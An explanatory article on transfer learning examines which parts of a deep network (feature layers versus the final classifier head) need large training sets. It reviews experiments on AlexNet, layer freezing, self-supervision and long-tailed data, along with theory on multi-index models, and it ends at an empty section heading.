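# Which Parts of a Deep Network Need Large Training Sets, and Why Transfer Learning Needs Few Labels

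## The two parts of a deep network and what "needing data" means

A deep neural network is a function that passes its input through many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers, called labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a network from random weights usually takes a great many labelled examples. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Yet people now routinely build good classifiers from a few hundred labelled examples by adapting a network already trained on other data, a method called transfer learning. Dividing the network into two parts helps explain how both facts can be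 true.

### One image, followed through the network

Most classification networks end in a single plain linear layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, treat everything before that layer as one function and the layer itself as another, and the same cut works for almost any network:

f(x) = W·φ(x)

Here x is the input and φ is the *feature transformation*, the function computed by all the layers before the last one. It turns an input into a list of p numbers, its *features*. W is the *head*, or final classifier, the last layer, which turns features into a prediction. (Most heads also add a constant for each class, which the formula leaves out.) With C classes, W is a matrix with C rows, one per class, and p columns, one per feature. The score of a class is the sum of the features weighted by its row, and the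 prediction is the class with the highest score.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet layer by layer. The input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It first passes through five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and outputs 253,440 numbers. The fifth outputs 43,264. Next come two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Each produces 4,096 numbers, and the second layer's output is φ(x). The head multiplies φ(x) by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns to produce 1,000 scores, one for each category in the contest.

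The 4,096 numbers describe the photograph in a much more convenient form than the pixels did, so the head needs only a weighted sum of them to classify it. Krizhevsky and colleagues searched for the training images whose feature lists were nearest to those of their test images. They got dogs for a dog and elephants for an elephant, in many different poses, although the pictures were not close pixel by pixel. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced what activates the filters of a very similar network. They found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth.

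Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and kept training them well after the error on the training images had reached zero. The feature lists of all training images in a class shrank towards a single point, and the head's decision converged on choosing the class whose average feature list is nearest. Such a head amounts to a table of class averages, so a handful of labelled examples could plausibly be enough to set one. But the networks had trained on these classes, and the result doesn't show whether images of a new class also cluster together.

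### Freezing, probing, fine-tuning

In a transfer-learning tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, the task is to tell ants from bees using about 120 training images of each. This example is small enough to show what the terms mean.

*Training from scratch* would mean setting every weight to a random value and training all the layers on those 240 images. The alternative starts with *pretraining*, the earlier training that produced the feature transformation using different and usually larger data. The task and data used in pretraining are the *source*, here ImageNet, and the new task and data are the *target*, here ants and bees.

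Suppose the pretrained network is AlexNet. *Frozen* layers keep their weights while other layers train. If all seven layers of φ are frozen, the 240 photographs pass through them once and come out as 240 lists of 4,096 numbers, which stay the same throughout training. A *linear probe* is a linear head trained on frozen features. For ants and bees, one would replace the 1,000-class head with a two-class head and train its 8,194 adjustable numbers (4,096 × 2 weights and 2 constants). The probe can be used as the finished classifier, and its accuracy on unseen images also shows how well the features separate ants from bees. *Fine-tuning* starts from the same pretrained weights but continues to train some or all of the pretrained layers on the target data, so a filter that responds to insect legs in general might change to respond to features specific to bee legs.

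The ants and bees images are a small subset of ImageNet, as PyTorch points out. A network pretrained on ImageNet may have already trained on these photographs, so a good score on them can make transfer learning look more effective than it is.

The AlexNet work already included fine-tuning. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained one network on 15 million images in 22,000 categories and then fine-tuned it on the contest's data. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses on 16.6% of images, against 18.2% for a single network trained on the contest data alone. The pretrained network also had an extra convolutional layer, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

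*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. A *learning curve* plots error against the number of training examples, so the sample complexity for a given error is the point where the curve reaches that error. Thrun's early paper *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* compared methods that learned only from pictures of a shoe and a pair of sunglasses with methods that could also use 100 images of each of five other objects. With one picture of each target object, an ordinary neural network got 59.7% of test images right, where guessing gets 50%, and a network with transfer got 74.8%. With 20 training examples, the gap shrank from fifteen points to about two, with the networks at 88.4% and 90.8%. But for a simpler method that averages over stored examples, learning a representation from the other objects still raised accuracy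 by eleven points at 20 examples. The claim that transfer reduces the need for data is therefore vague unless it specifies the method and either the number of labels or the error.

*Self-supervised learning* is training on unlabelled data with targets made from the data themselves, for instance by hiding a word in a sentence and training the network to predict it. A network trained this way can need many examples without needing many labels.

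### Why counting weights does not settle it

The part of a network with the most weights is not necessarily the part that needs the most data. AlexNet is a good example to examine. Johnson (2019), in a University of Michigan lecture, lists the weights of its fully connected layers, and the sizes of its convolutional layers follow from the filter dimensions that Krizhevsky and colleagues give.

| Part of AlexNet | Weights | Share |
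|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 3.8% |
| First fully connected layer (9,216 × 4,096) | 37.7 million | 61.9% |
| Second fully connected layer (4,096 × 4,096) | 16.8 million | 27.5% |
| Head (4,096 × 1,000) | 4.1 million | 6.7% |

Whether the feature transformation or the classifier holds most of the weights depends on where we divide the network. If we divide it just before the head, the feature transformation holds 93% of the weights. But many people call all three fully connected layers "the classifier", and by that definition the classifier holds 96%.

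The number of weights in a layer also doesn't determine how much it contributes to accuracy. Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from AlexNet and retrained what was left from scratch. Removing the two hidden fully connected layers, which hold 54.5 million weights, raised the share of images whose top guess was wrong from 40.5% to 44.8%. (The head grows to 9.2 million weights because it now attaches to 9,216 features.) Removing the third and fourth convolutional layers instead, which hold only about 1.5 million weights, raised the error slightly more, to 45.4%. Removing both pairs raised it to 71.3%. All of these networks trained on the full 1.3 million images, however, so the experiment can't show which layers would suffer first with fewer images.

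A weight count can also be compared with the number of labels. A head for 10 classes on 2,048 features, a common size today, has 2,048 × 10 weights and 10 constants, or 20,490 numbers. At one label per number, it would need about 2,000 labelled images per class. But AlexNet had about fifty weights for every training image. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it overfitted badly without countermeasures such as random crops and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. With these countermeasures, it beat the best earlier results by a wide margin on images outside its training set.

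A head can also be trained with far fewer labels than it has weights. Zeiler and Fergus froze seven layers of their ImageNet network and trained a new head on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. With 30 images per class, roughly 3,000 labels in total, the network reached 86.5% accuracy. They explain that this works with little data because the head has relatively few parameters. The head is small compared with the full network's 60 million parameters, but a hundred classes on 4,096 features still require about 400,000 weights. A likelier explanation is that the labels only have to identify one setting of the weights that works, and many settings work when the features already separate the classes well.

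### Where the idea comes from

The idea that tasks can share features predates AlexNet. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, gave one network several outputs on top of a shared hidden layer. A simulated road-following network that also predicted quantities such as the position of the road's edges made about 16% less steering error than the best network trained on the same images for steering alone. Thrun's shoe and sunglasses example also dates from the 1990s, as does the theory. Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, a mid-1990s paper that went online much later, divided a network into a large shared representation network and a small output network for each task, and showed that n tasks learned together need on the order of a + b/n examples each. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, interprets a as the number of examples a task would need if the right features were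 already known, while b grows with the range of possible features. Later bounds on the number of labels a new classifier needs build on this work.

### Three claims that get run together

"Transfer learning needs few labels" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One meaning is that *with good features, the head needs few labels*. The number it needs is Baxter's a. Freezing the feature transformation and varying only the number of target labels tests this claim by giving the learning curve of a linear probe. On Caltech-101, the Zeiler and Fergus probe reached 83.8% with 15 images per class and 86.5% with 30, so doubling the labels added only 2.7 points and the curve was already flattening. The same frozen features did less well on PASCAL, a set of photographs of whole scenes, where they fell 3.2 points short of the leading method. If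 "good" just means that a head can learn quickly on the features, the claim is true by definition, so it needs some check on the features besides the result it is supposed to explain.

"Needing data" can also mean that *finding good features takes many examples*. Experiments test this by varying the data the feature layers learn from while giving the head plenty. A comparison with training from scratch is weaker evidence, though people often cite it. Trained from scratch on the same 30 images per class, the same architecture reached 46.5% on Caltech-101. The head and the features learned together from those images, so either could in principle explain the 40-point shortfall. The frozen result makes the head an unlikely cause, since 3,000 labels were enough for it when the features were good. But the comparison shows only that 3,000 images were too few for this large network, not how many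 would have been enough or whether a smaller network would have done better.

The last and most ambitious meaning is that *reusing features removes the need for data*. Testing this requires counting all the data, source and target, because reuse may only move the need to pretraining. The features used with the 3,000 Caltech labels were learned from 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images, so the total for a single target task went up by a lot. Reuse saves data overall only when other tasks use the same features. In Baxter's formula, each of n tasks needs a + b/n examples, for a total of na + b. The b examples for learning the features are still needed, but the n tasks share them.

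Baxter also ran a toy experiment in which small networks learned functions of ten binary inputs that depend only on how many inputs are 1. A network trained on one task with 131 examples learned that task perfectly, but its features failed to separate inputs that other tasks would need to tell apart. With 13 tasks and 31 examples of each, the features were perfect. The number of examples per task can therefore fall while the total grows, here from 131 to 403. The ratio means little, because these are the sample sizes Baxter chose to plot, not the smallest that would work. Self-supervised pretraining makes the total even harder to count, because it can use an enormous number of examples and no labels. A linear probe's learning curve doesn't show this total, however quickly it drops, because its horizontal axis leaves out the source data.

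## Testing which layers need many examples

Training a whole network on fewer examples shows how much accuracy it loses, but not which layers cause the loss. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained a near copy of AlexNet on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet. The network classified 55.2% of unseen images correctly with up to 1,300 training images per class, 47.6% with 500 and 38.4% with 250.

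Inspecting the features at every depth doesn't fully show which layers need many examples. Ho (2022), in *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, trained a small digit classifier once on 60,000 images and once on 10,000. At the output of each layer, Ho counted how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to a different class. For unseen digits, this error fell below 1.5% in the final layers of the network trained on 60,000 images and stayed above 2% in the other. The convolutional and pooling layers near the input barely changed as training went on. The last layers may not be the ones that need the data, though, because they depend on the output of the earlier layers. In the second network, those earlier layers had also trained on only 10,000 images, so the higher error at the end may have started much earlier in the network.

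### Changing the data for one block at a time

A better test varies the data for one block of layers and holds the data for all the others fixed:

1. Train the whole network on n examples and keep only the block under test.
2. Freeze that block, give the other layers new random weights and train them on a large data set that stays the same for every n.
3. Measure accuracy on unseen examples, then repeat with a different n.

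The result is a learning curve for the block alone. If the block starts at the input, a linear probe on its output can replace the retraining in step 2, provided that the probe always trains on the same large labelled set. This takes much less compute. However, early layers can be useful to the layers above them even if a linear probe does badly on their output.

The curve needs two controls. In the *random-weight control*, the block keeps its random starting weights and never trains. Untrained layers often produce usable features, and without this control the experimenter would credit learning with accuracy that comes from the architecture. In the *same-task control*, the block comes from a network trained on exactly the data that the other layers will now train on. The frozen block has then missed nothing, so any loss compared with the original network comes from cutting the network in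 two and retraining one part. With A for accuracy, the share of the benefit of learning that n examples deliver is

share(n) = (A(n) − A(random)) / (A(all data) − A(random))

The number of training steps should also stay fixed, because a network trained for the usual number of passes over a smaller dataset takes fewer steps and may be undertrained. Researchers also need to check that training converged, or they may mistake a training failure for a shortage of examples. With 5 to 100 images per class, or at most 100,000 in total, the networks of Yosinski and colleagues performed at chance level because training converged poorly. Zeiler and Fergus had trained a very similar network from scratch on 30 images per class without such a collapse, so the training settings probably explain more of the failure than the number of images does.

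### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

In their main experiment, Yosinski and colleagues varied which data a block of layers learned from but kept the amount the same. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each group. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network does as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general enough to work for both sets of classes.

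The same-task control copies the first n layers of the B network, freezes them, and retrains the rest on B. For n = 1 and 2, accuracy stayed at 62.5%. Freezing three to six layers lowered accuracy, most of all at four and five, though at six it was almost back to normal. This drop is unexpected because the original network already had upper layers that worked well with the frozen ones.

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the dip to what they call *fragile co-adaptation*. When a whole network trains at once, neighbouring layers come to depend on each other's particular weights. If the fourth layer is frozen and the fifth restarts from random weights, gradient descent must find new weights for the fifth that work with the fixed fourth, and it doesn't always succeed. There is less to relearn near the output. With seven layers frozen, only the head is trained, and fitting a linear head with the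 usual loss is a convex problem, which has no poor local minima. Relearning the last two layers also turned out to be easy.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B with almost no loss of accuracy. Also copying layer 3 lowered accuracy slightly, and copying layers 4 to 7 lowered it further. With all seven layers copied, accuracy was about 8 points below that of a network trained on B. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss also appears in the same-task control, so it comes from cutting the network. Without this control, the results would suggest that features become steadily more specific to their task from the fourth layer on. The mismatch between the two sets of classes accounts for most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7. When Yosinski and colleagues replaced the random split with man-made objects against natural ones, the loss at the last copied layer grew to 25 points.

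This experiment shows that gradient descent can relearn the last layers of a network when labels are plentiful. The target set had 645,000 labelled images, about 1,290 per class, to fit roughly 2 million weights when relearning the last layer and about 19 million when relearning the last two. The experiment therefore can't prove that these layers need little data, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Results for frozen features with small labelled sets come from other experiments.

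When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers continue to train on B, the networks that had started with layers from A scored 1.6 points higher on average than the network trained only on B, and 2.1 points higher when at least five layers had been copied. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks restarted from B's own layers trained for just as long and showed no such improvement. The feature layers could therefore learn more than they had from 645,000 images, and they learned some of it from images of entirely different classes.

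### The same experiment on newer networks

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, presented in 2025 by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, suggests that the pattern is due in good part to the network used in 2014. They repeated the split between man-made and natural classes with ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network. With all 49 of its convolutional layers copied from the man-made half and frozen, ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy on the natural half. Smaller networks of the same family, with 18 and 34 layers, kept much less, close to the 2014 result. If specialisation were a fixed property of late layers, the deeper and more accurate networks should have lost more accuracy in the transfer.

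They also ran the experiment in reverse on the 18-layer network, freezing layers from the output end and retraining the early ones. By the reasoning of 2014, the result would imply that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised. More likely, accuracy drops as more layers are frozen, whichever end the freezing starts from. The original design would then partly confound a layer's depth with the number of frozen layers.

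Babaiee and colleagues then tested ConvNeXt, a network that splits each convolution into two steps. *Depthwise* filters look for a spatial pattern, such as an edge, in one channel at a time. *Pointwise* weights, which are far more numerous, then mix the channels at each position. With all its depthwise filters copied from a network trained on the man-made half and frozen, ConvNeXt reached 86.9% on the natural half, the same as a network trained there from scratch. Repeating the filters of just the first three layers through the whole network also gave 86.9%. On a set of 101 kinds of food, the network reached 87.6% when trained normally, but 63.6% when its own trained pointwise weights were frozen and the rest was retrained. Because accuracy fell 24 points even on the same task, freezing can't show whether the pointwise weights need a lot of data. The claim that "deep filters are general"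 therefore applies to the small depthwise part of such a network.

The study also compared depthwise filters learned from different datasets, ranging from about 2,000 flower photographs to 1.2 million ImageNet images. Filters from larger datasets generally did better, even when the subject was unrelated. On the food pictures, accuracy was 8.2 points lower with filters learned from flowers than with the network's own filters, and 0.3 points higher with filters from ImageNet. A classifier trained on about 4,000 images of cat and dog breeds reached 52.4% accuracy with its own filters frozen and 61.9% with filters learned from food.

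Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, though. For the cats and dogs, filters from 50,000 hand-drawn sketches gave 63.9%, while filters from ImageNet, which has over twenty times as many images, gave 56.0%. Every source network also trained for 300 passes over its own data, or about 600,000 image presentations for the flowers and 22.5 million for the food. Filters from small sets therefore had much less training as well as fewer images.

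A follow-up by the same group, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), reports that the thousands of depthwise filters in such networks are mostly scaled and shifted copies of only eight patterns. If so, there is little to learn in these filters, and in principle a modest number of images could be enough to train them.

### Random filters

Some networks do surprisingly well with untrained filters. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues passed Caltech-101 images through a single convolutional layer with random filters, followed by pooling, which combines neighbouring responses. A linear classifier on the output got 53% right. Learning the filters raised this to only 54.2%.

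Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, worked out why. They studied a unit that slides a filter f over a patch of the image x, squares each response and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, a Fourier transform turns the sliding into multiplication, and the unit's output becomes, up to a constant,

p(x) = Σ |f̂(ω)|² · |x̂(ω)|²

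where the sum runs over spatial frequencies ω, and f̂ and x̂ are the strengths of each frequency in the filter and in the patch. For a patch of fixed total energy, the output is greatest when all the energy sits at the filter's strongest frequency. Even a random filter has a strongest frequency, so the unit responds selectively to stripes of a particular width and direction. The formula contains only the magnitude of x̂, which stays the same when the stripes shift sideways, so the unit also ignores small changes of position. Saxe and colleagues proved that an ordinary filter, which doesn't wrap around, behaves almost the same way if the patch is large compared with the filter. Selectivity and tolerance to shifts are both useful for recognising objects, and here both come from the architecture without a single training example.

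They then found that training the weights improved all 11 architectures they tested. On small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy, against 53.2% for the best random one. But a well-chosen architecture with random weights often beat a poorly chosen one with trained weights. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys, a single layer of random filters reached 95.2%. This was higher than the 94.4% that Jarrett and colleagues had reached with trained convolutional networks, but below the best result of 97.2%.

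Yosinski and colleagues could not reproduce this on ImageNet. With random weights in the first layer or two and the rest trained, accuracy fell quickly, and with three or more random layers it was near chance. They note that their network differed from the small ones in several ways, including its nonlinearity, and that training failed to converge with three random layers. Their result is better evidence of the difficulty of training on top of random layers than of a lack of information in those layers. A linear probe on the fifth convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet still classifies 14.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

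Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the random filters may have looked good in 2009 because the trained networks they were compared with were overfitting to Caltech-101, a small data set. On the same data set, Zeiler and Fergus's frozen ImageNet features beat both the random and the learned filters of 2009 by more than 30 points, though their network was also deeper. Still, the random filters probably came close to the learned ones because Caltech-101 had too few images to teach the filters much.

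### Learning layers from a single photograph

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, came closest to the general test because they varied the number of images used to learn the features and kept almost everything else fixed. They trained AlexNet without labels, replacing ImageNet's 1,281,167 images with the same number of altered copies of 1,000 images, ten images or one image, so the number of training steps stayed the same. They made the copies by taking random crops and rescaling them, rotating them by up to 35 degrees, flipping them and changing their colour. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on each of its five convolutional layers, always with the full labelled ImageNet set so that a shortage of labels would not limit the probes.

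One of their three training methods was RotNet, which rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation. The table gives the accuracy of its probes and the share of the gain over random weights recovered with one photograph and with 1,000 images.

| Data for the feature layers | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
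| RotNet, 1 photograph | 19.9% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
| RotNet, 1,000 images | 21.0% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| RotNet, 1.28 million images | 18.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Training with labels, 1.28 million images | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| *Share of RotNet's gain from 1 photograph* | 115% | 90% | 63% | 52% | 35% |
| *Share of RotNet's gain from 1,000 images* | 131% | 112% | 90% | 81% | 68% |

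Deeper layers need more images. One photograph is enough for the first layer and nearly enough for the second, because their filters respond to edges, colours and simple textures that occur in almost any picture. In the fifth layer, one photograph gives about a third of the benefit of the full set, and a thousand images, less than a tenth of a per cent of ImageNet, give two thirds. All five layers were trained on the same images, so the fifth layer's results reflect a shortage of images for the layers below it as well as for the fifth layer itself.

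"One photograph" also slightly understates the amount of training data. The picture had 2,560 × 1,920 pixels, and the smallest crops covered a thousandth of its area, so the network saw over a million different fragments. Much of the performance came from the alterations. In a smaller test, Asano and colleagues trained a different kind of network on one drawing. A probe on its second layer classified 56.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without alterations and 72.3% with all of them, against 55.5% for random weights. The alterations reflect things the designers already knew about pictures, for instance that an object is still the same object when it is smaller or slightly tilted. Such knowledge can replace images in the early layers, but no one has an equally simple list of alterations that turns one breed of dog into another.

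The deep layers are also limited by the training method. RotNet's probes get worse after the third layer, even with 1.28 million images, while those of the network trained with labels keep improving. At conv5, going from 1,000 images to all of ImageNet adds 7.1 points for RotNet. Replacing the rotation task with class labels, on the same images, adds another 14.0 points at conv5 but only half a point at conv1. Telling which way up a picture is evidently doesn't require most of the distinctions that the labels do. The labelled network also has an advantage because the probe's task is exactly the one it trained on. If training with labels sets the 100% mark instead of RotNet, RotNet recovers 68% of the gain at conv2 and 21% at conv5 from one photograph, and only 62% at conv5 from all of ImageNet. These percentages therefore depend on the method as well as the data set. DeepCluster, which trains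 the network to predict which automatically formed cluster an image falls into, showed a similar decline with depth. BiGAN, which learns by generating images, failed to converge with 10 or 1,000 images, and with 10 it scored below random weights in every layer after the first.

Asano and colleagues conclude that one image can teach the first few layers as well as millions of labelled images can, but their own retraining experiment supports this less well for the second layer. They froze the first two layers learned from the photograph and trained all the others on ImageNet with labels. The best result, from DeepCluster, was 52.5%, against 59.4% with full supervision and 42.6% with two random layers. Yosinski and colleagues had found that freezing two layers does not in itself lower accuracy, so the 7-point gap probably reflects poorer features. The gap closed when the two layers could continue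 to train. One photograph therefore gives the early layers a very good starting point, but they still need some further training.

### Different data for the features and the head

Researchers can test the head in the same way, by changing its training data while keeping the features fixed. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie et al., 2019) did this with data in which some classes are common and others rare. The main data set was a subset of ImageNet with 1,280 images of the most common class and 5 of the rarest, and the test set had the same number of images from every class.

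During training, the probability of drawing an image from class j was

p_j = n_j^q / Σ n_i^q

where n_j is the number of images in that class. With q = 1, every image is equally likely, so common classes dominate. With q = 0, every class is equally likely, and each picture of the rarest class turns up 256 times as often as a picture of the most common one. Kang and colleagues trained a 50-layer network with one setting, then froze its features and trained a new head with q = 0. In the table, common classes have more than 100 images and rare ones fewer than 20.

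| How the network trained | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together, images equally likely | 65.9% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Everything together, classes equally likely | 61.8% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Features from the first row, new head with classes equally likely | 61.5% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| As above, but also retraining the last block of feature layers | 61.4% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
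| As above, but retraining the whole network | 55.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

The networks in the first and third rows have the same features, learned from the same images, and differ only in the head. Changing the head raised accuracy on the rare classes from 7.7% to 27.0%, so the features already contained much information about these classes that the first head did not use. The first head did poorly on them because classes with more images had ended up with larger weights, and therefore higher scores. Learning one scaling factor per class (1,000 numbers in all), while keeping the direction of each class's weights fixed, brought overall accuracy to 49.9%. A head made of class averages, which requires no further training, reached 47.3%.

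The pattern mostly held on two other data sets. On photographs of places, with features pretrained on ImageNet, rescaling the weights raised accuracy on the rare classes from 8.2% to 31.8%. On iNaturalist, a naturally unbalanced collection of 8,142 species, rescaling raised overall accuracy from the original head's 65.8% to 69.3%, but using class averages lowered it to 63.1%. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) calls this study the pioneering work on training the two parts separately and describes several later methods that improve only the head's training stage.

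Drawing every image with equal probability produced the best features but the worst head. A plausible reason is that equal probability shows the feature layers the greatest variety of pictures, while balancing the classes repeats the same five photographs. That would fit the results of Yosinski and colleagues, whose features improved with images of classes that were not part of the final task. The head needed the right class proportions, which could be provided without any new images.

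However, Kang and colleagues changed the balance of the data but not its amount, so their results don't include a learning curve for either the features or the head. Even with the new head, accuracy on the rare classes was less than half that on the common ones. The features may still have been poor for those classes, or there may have been too few images to place the head correctly. To find out which, one would have to train the head alone on more labelled images of the rare classes and see whether the gap closes.

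## Why learning the features takes many examples

Experiments on real networks can show which layers lose accuracy when data are scarce, but rarely why, because nobody knows the ideal features for photographs. In an artificial task with known ideal features, researchers can count the examples each part of the network needs. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) did this for a small network in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*.

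### A task with hidden directions

Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is

y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x) + noise

Here u₁ to u_r are fixed directions in the input space, each product u·x is a weighted sum of the d inputs, and g is a polynomial of degree p. If d = 1,000, r = 3 and p = 4, an input consists of a thousand numbers, but the label depends on only three weighted sums of them. An ideal feature transformation would output only functions of these three sums.

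The learner has to find both the directions and the polynomial from the labels, because the inputs vary equally in every direction and so contain no information about either. Photographs have structure that self-supervised learning can use without labels, so the model covers only learning features from labels.

The network has one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = Σ a_j · ReLU(w_j·x + b_j)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights w_j and constants b_j make up the feature transformation, and the weights a_j are the head.

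### What generic features cost

The simplest approach is to leave the first layer at its random starting weights and train only the head. Random features favour no direction over any other, so training the head means fitting a general polynomial of degree 4 in 1,000 variables, which has about 42 billion coefficients. Ignoring constant factors, this takes d^p = 1,000^4 = 10^12 examples.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) that extra examples help kernel methods only in jumps. These methods amount to training a head on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features, and the result covers features that treat all directions alike. With d inputs and more than d^l but fewer than d^(l+1) examples, such a method can fit at most a polynomial of degree l. For 1,000 inputs, it needs somewhat more than a million examples to learn the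 quadratic part of the target and somewhat more than a billion to learn the cubic part. The same limit applies to very wide networks whose features hardly change during training (the lazy regime).

### One large gradient step

Damian and colleagues first fit a constant and a linear function to the labels and subtract both. They then train the first layer with a single large gradient step, using a penalty on the old weights that cancels them exactly, so the new weights depend only on the gradient. Finally, they draw new random constants b_j, freeze the first layer and fit the head by regression.

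The step works because of what the gradient contains. At the start, the units come in pairs that cancel, so the network's output is zero. The gradient for a unit with weights w is then proportional to the average of y·x over the examples that activate the unit. For a very large number of examples, after the subtraction, this average is

Hw/√(2π) + smaller terms

H is the *average Hessian*, the table of the target function's second derivatives averaged over all inputs, which describes how the function curves. The function is flat in every direction that doesn't affect the label, so for any vector w, Hw is a combination of the hidden directions. For example, if the label is (u·x)², then H = 2uuᵀ and Hw = 2(u·w)u, so every unit ends up pointing along u or in the opposite direction, whatever its random start.

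The linear part has to be removed first because it would swamp this signal. It adds the same term, the function's average slope, to every unit's gradient, and that term is about √d times larger than Hw, or about 30 times for 1,000 inputs. If it were left in, all the units would turn nearly the same way, and the head could not recover the other two directions.

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. In d = 1,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the signal, Hw, has a size of only about 1/√d, or 0.03. An average over n examples has an error of about √(d/n). With 10,000 examples the error is 0.3, ten times the signal. The error falls to the size of the signal at n = d², or a million examples. Covering all r directions raises the requirement to about d²r.

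After the step, the network again has random features, but they now vary only within a three-dimensional space. The head has to fit a degree-4 polynomial in three variables, which has 35 coefficients instead of 42 billion. In the notation of the theorems, this takes r^p examples.

| What trains | Examples needed, without constants | d = 1,000, r = 3, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, on generic fixed features | d^p | 1,000,000,000,000 |
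| Features, then head, on the same examples | d²r + d·r^p | 3,081,000 |
| Features, then head, on fresh examples | d²r + r^p | 3,000,081 |
| Head only, on a second task with the same hidden directions | r^p | 81 |

Damian and colleagues think the extra factor of d in the second row comes from their proof, which has to account for the head being trained on the same examples that shaped the features.

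The last row gives their transfer theorem. They keep the first layer learned from one polynomial and retrain only the head on another that depends on the same directions. The number of target examples needed then doesn't depend on d, and no method can do substantially better for arbitrary polynomials, even if it is given the directions in advance.

Finding the three directions accounts for 3,000,000 of the 3,000,081 examples in the table's third row, and fitting the head accounts for the other 81. This is still far more efficient than using generic fixed features, which would take about 300,000 times as many examples. In Baxter's formula, a is 81 and b is 3 million, and several source tasks could share those 3 million examples.

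The term "fixed features" covers both random features and frozen pretrained features. Both leave only a head to train, but training it takes a trillion examples with random features and 81 with pretrained ones. The number depends on whether the features respond to the directions that determine the label.

The figure of 81 shows how the requirement scales, not how many labels to use in practice. The proven error bound is roughly proportional to the square root of r^p/N, where N is the number of target examples, so a tenfold smaller error takes about a hundred times as many labels. The bounds also grow if the label depends only weakly on one of the directions. This imbalance, measured by a number κ, multiplies the number of examples needed by κ² for the features and κ^(2p) for the head. At κ = 2, the features would need 12 million examples and the head about 21,000.

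Damian and colleagues also ran the method on a small problem with 10 inputs and one hidden direction. Half of the target's variance came from a quadratic term and half from a term of degree 4. The methods with fixed features learned only the quadratic half. The network that took the gradient step went from doing no better than a constant guess to having almost no error, without leveling off in between.

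### How low the cost of the features can go

Three directions in 1,000 dimensions are only 3,000 unknown numbers, so 3 million examples seems like a lot. Much of the excess comes from taking only one training step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, train the first layer for several steps on the same examples. Each step multiplies the weights by a noisy estimate of a matrix much like H, and repeated multiplication shrinks the noise relative to the signal. With d inputs and T steps, overcoming the noise takes about d^(1+1/T) examples. For 1,000 inputs, that is a million examples with one step, 32,000 with two and 10,000 with three.

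More steps are not always better, because every unit turns towards the strongest direction and the weakest direction fades. Zhang and colleagues found that the best number of steps grows very slowly, as the square root of log d. Training for that long brings the number of examples needed close to d, the lowest any method can achieve. Learning the features still takes more examples than learning the head when d is large, because the number the head needs again doesn't depend on d. But the gap is much smaller than the 2022 result suggested.

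A learner can also find the hidden directions with far fewer examples than it needs to predict well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fitted an ordinary kernel method to inputs made of +1s and −1s and examined the slopes of the fitted function. If the quadratic part of the target involves all the hidden directions, slightly more than d² examples are enough to recover them from these slopes. For a target of degree 4, the kernel method itself would need about d⁴ examples to predict accurately. One can therefore recover the directions first, reduce each input to its three coordinates along them, and fit the polynomial to those.

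### When the average Hessian is blind

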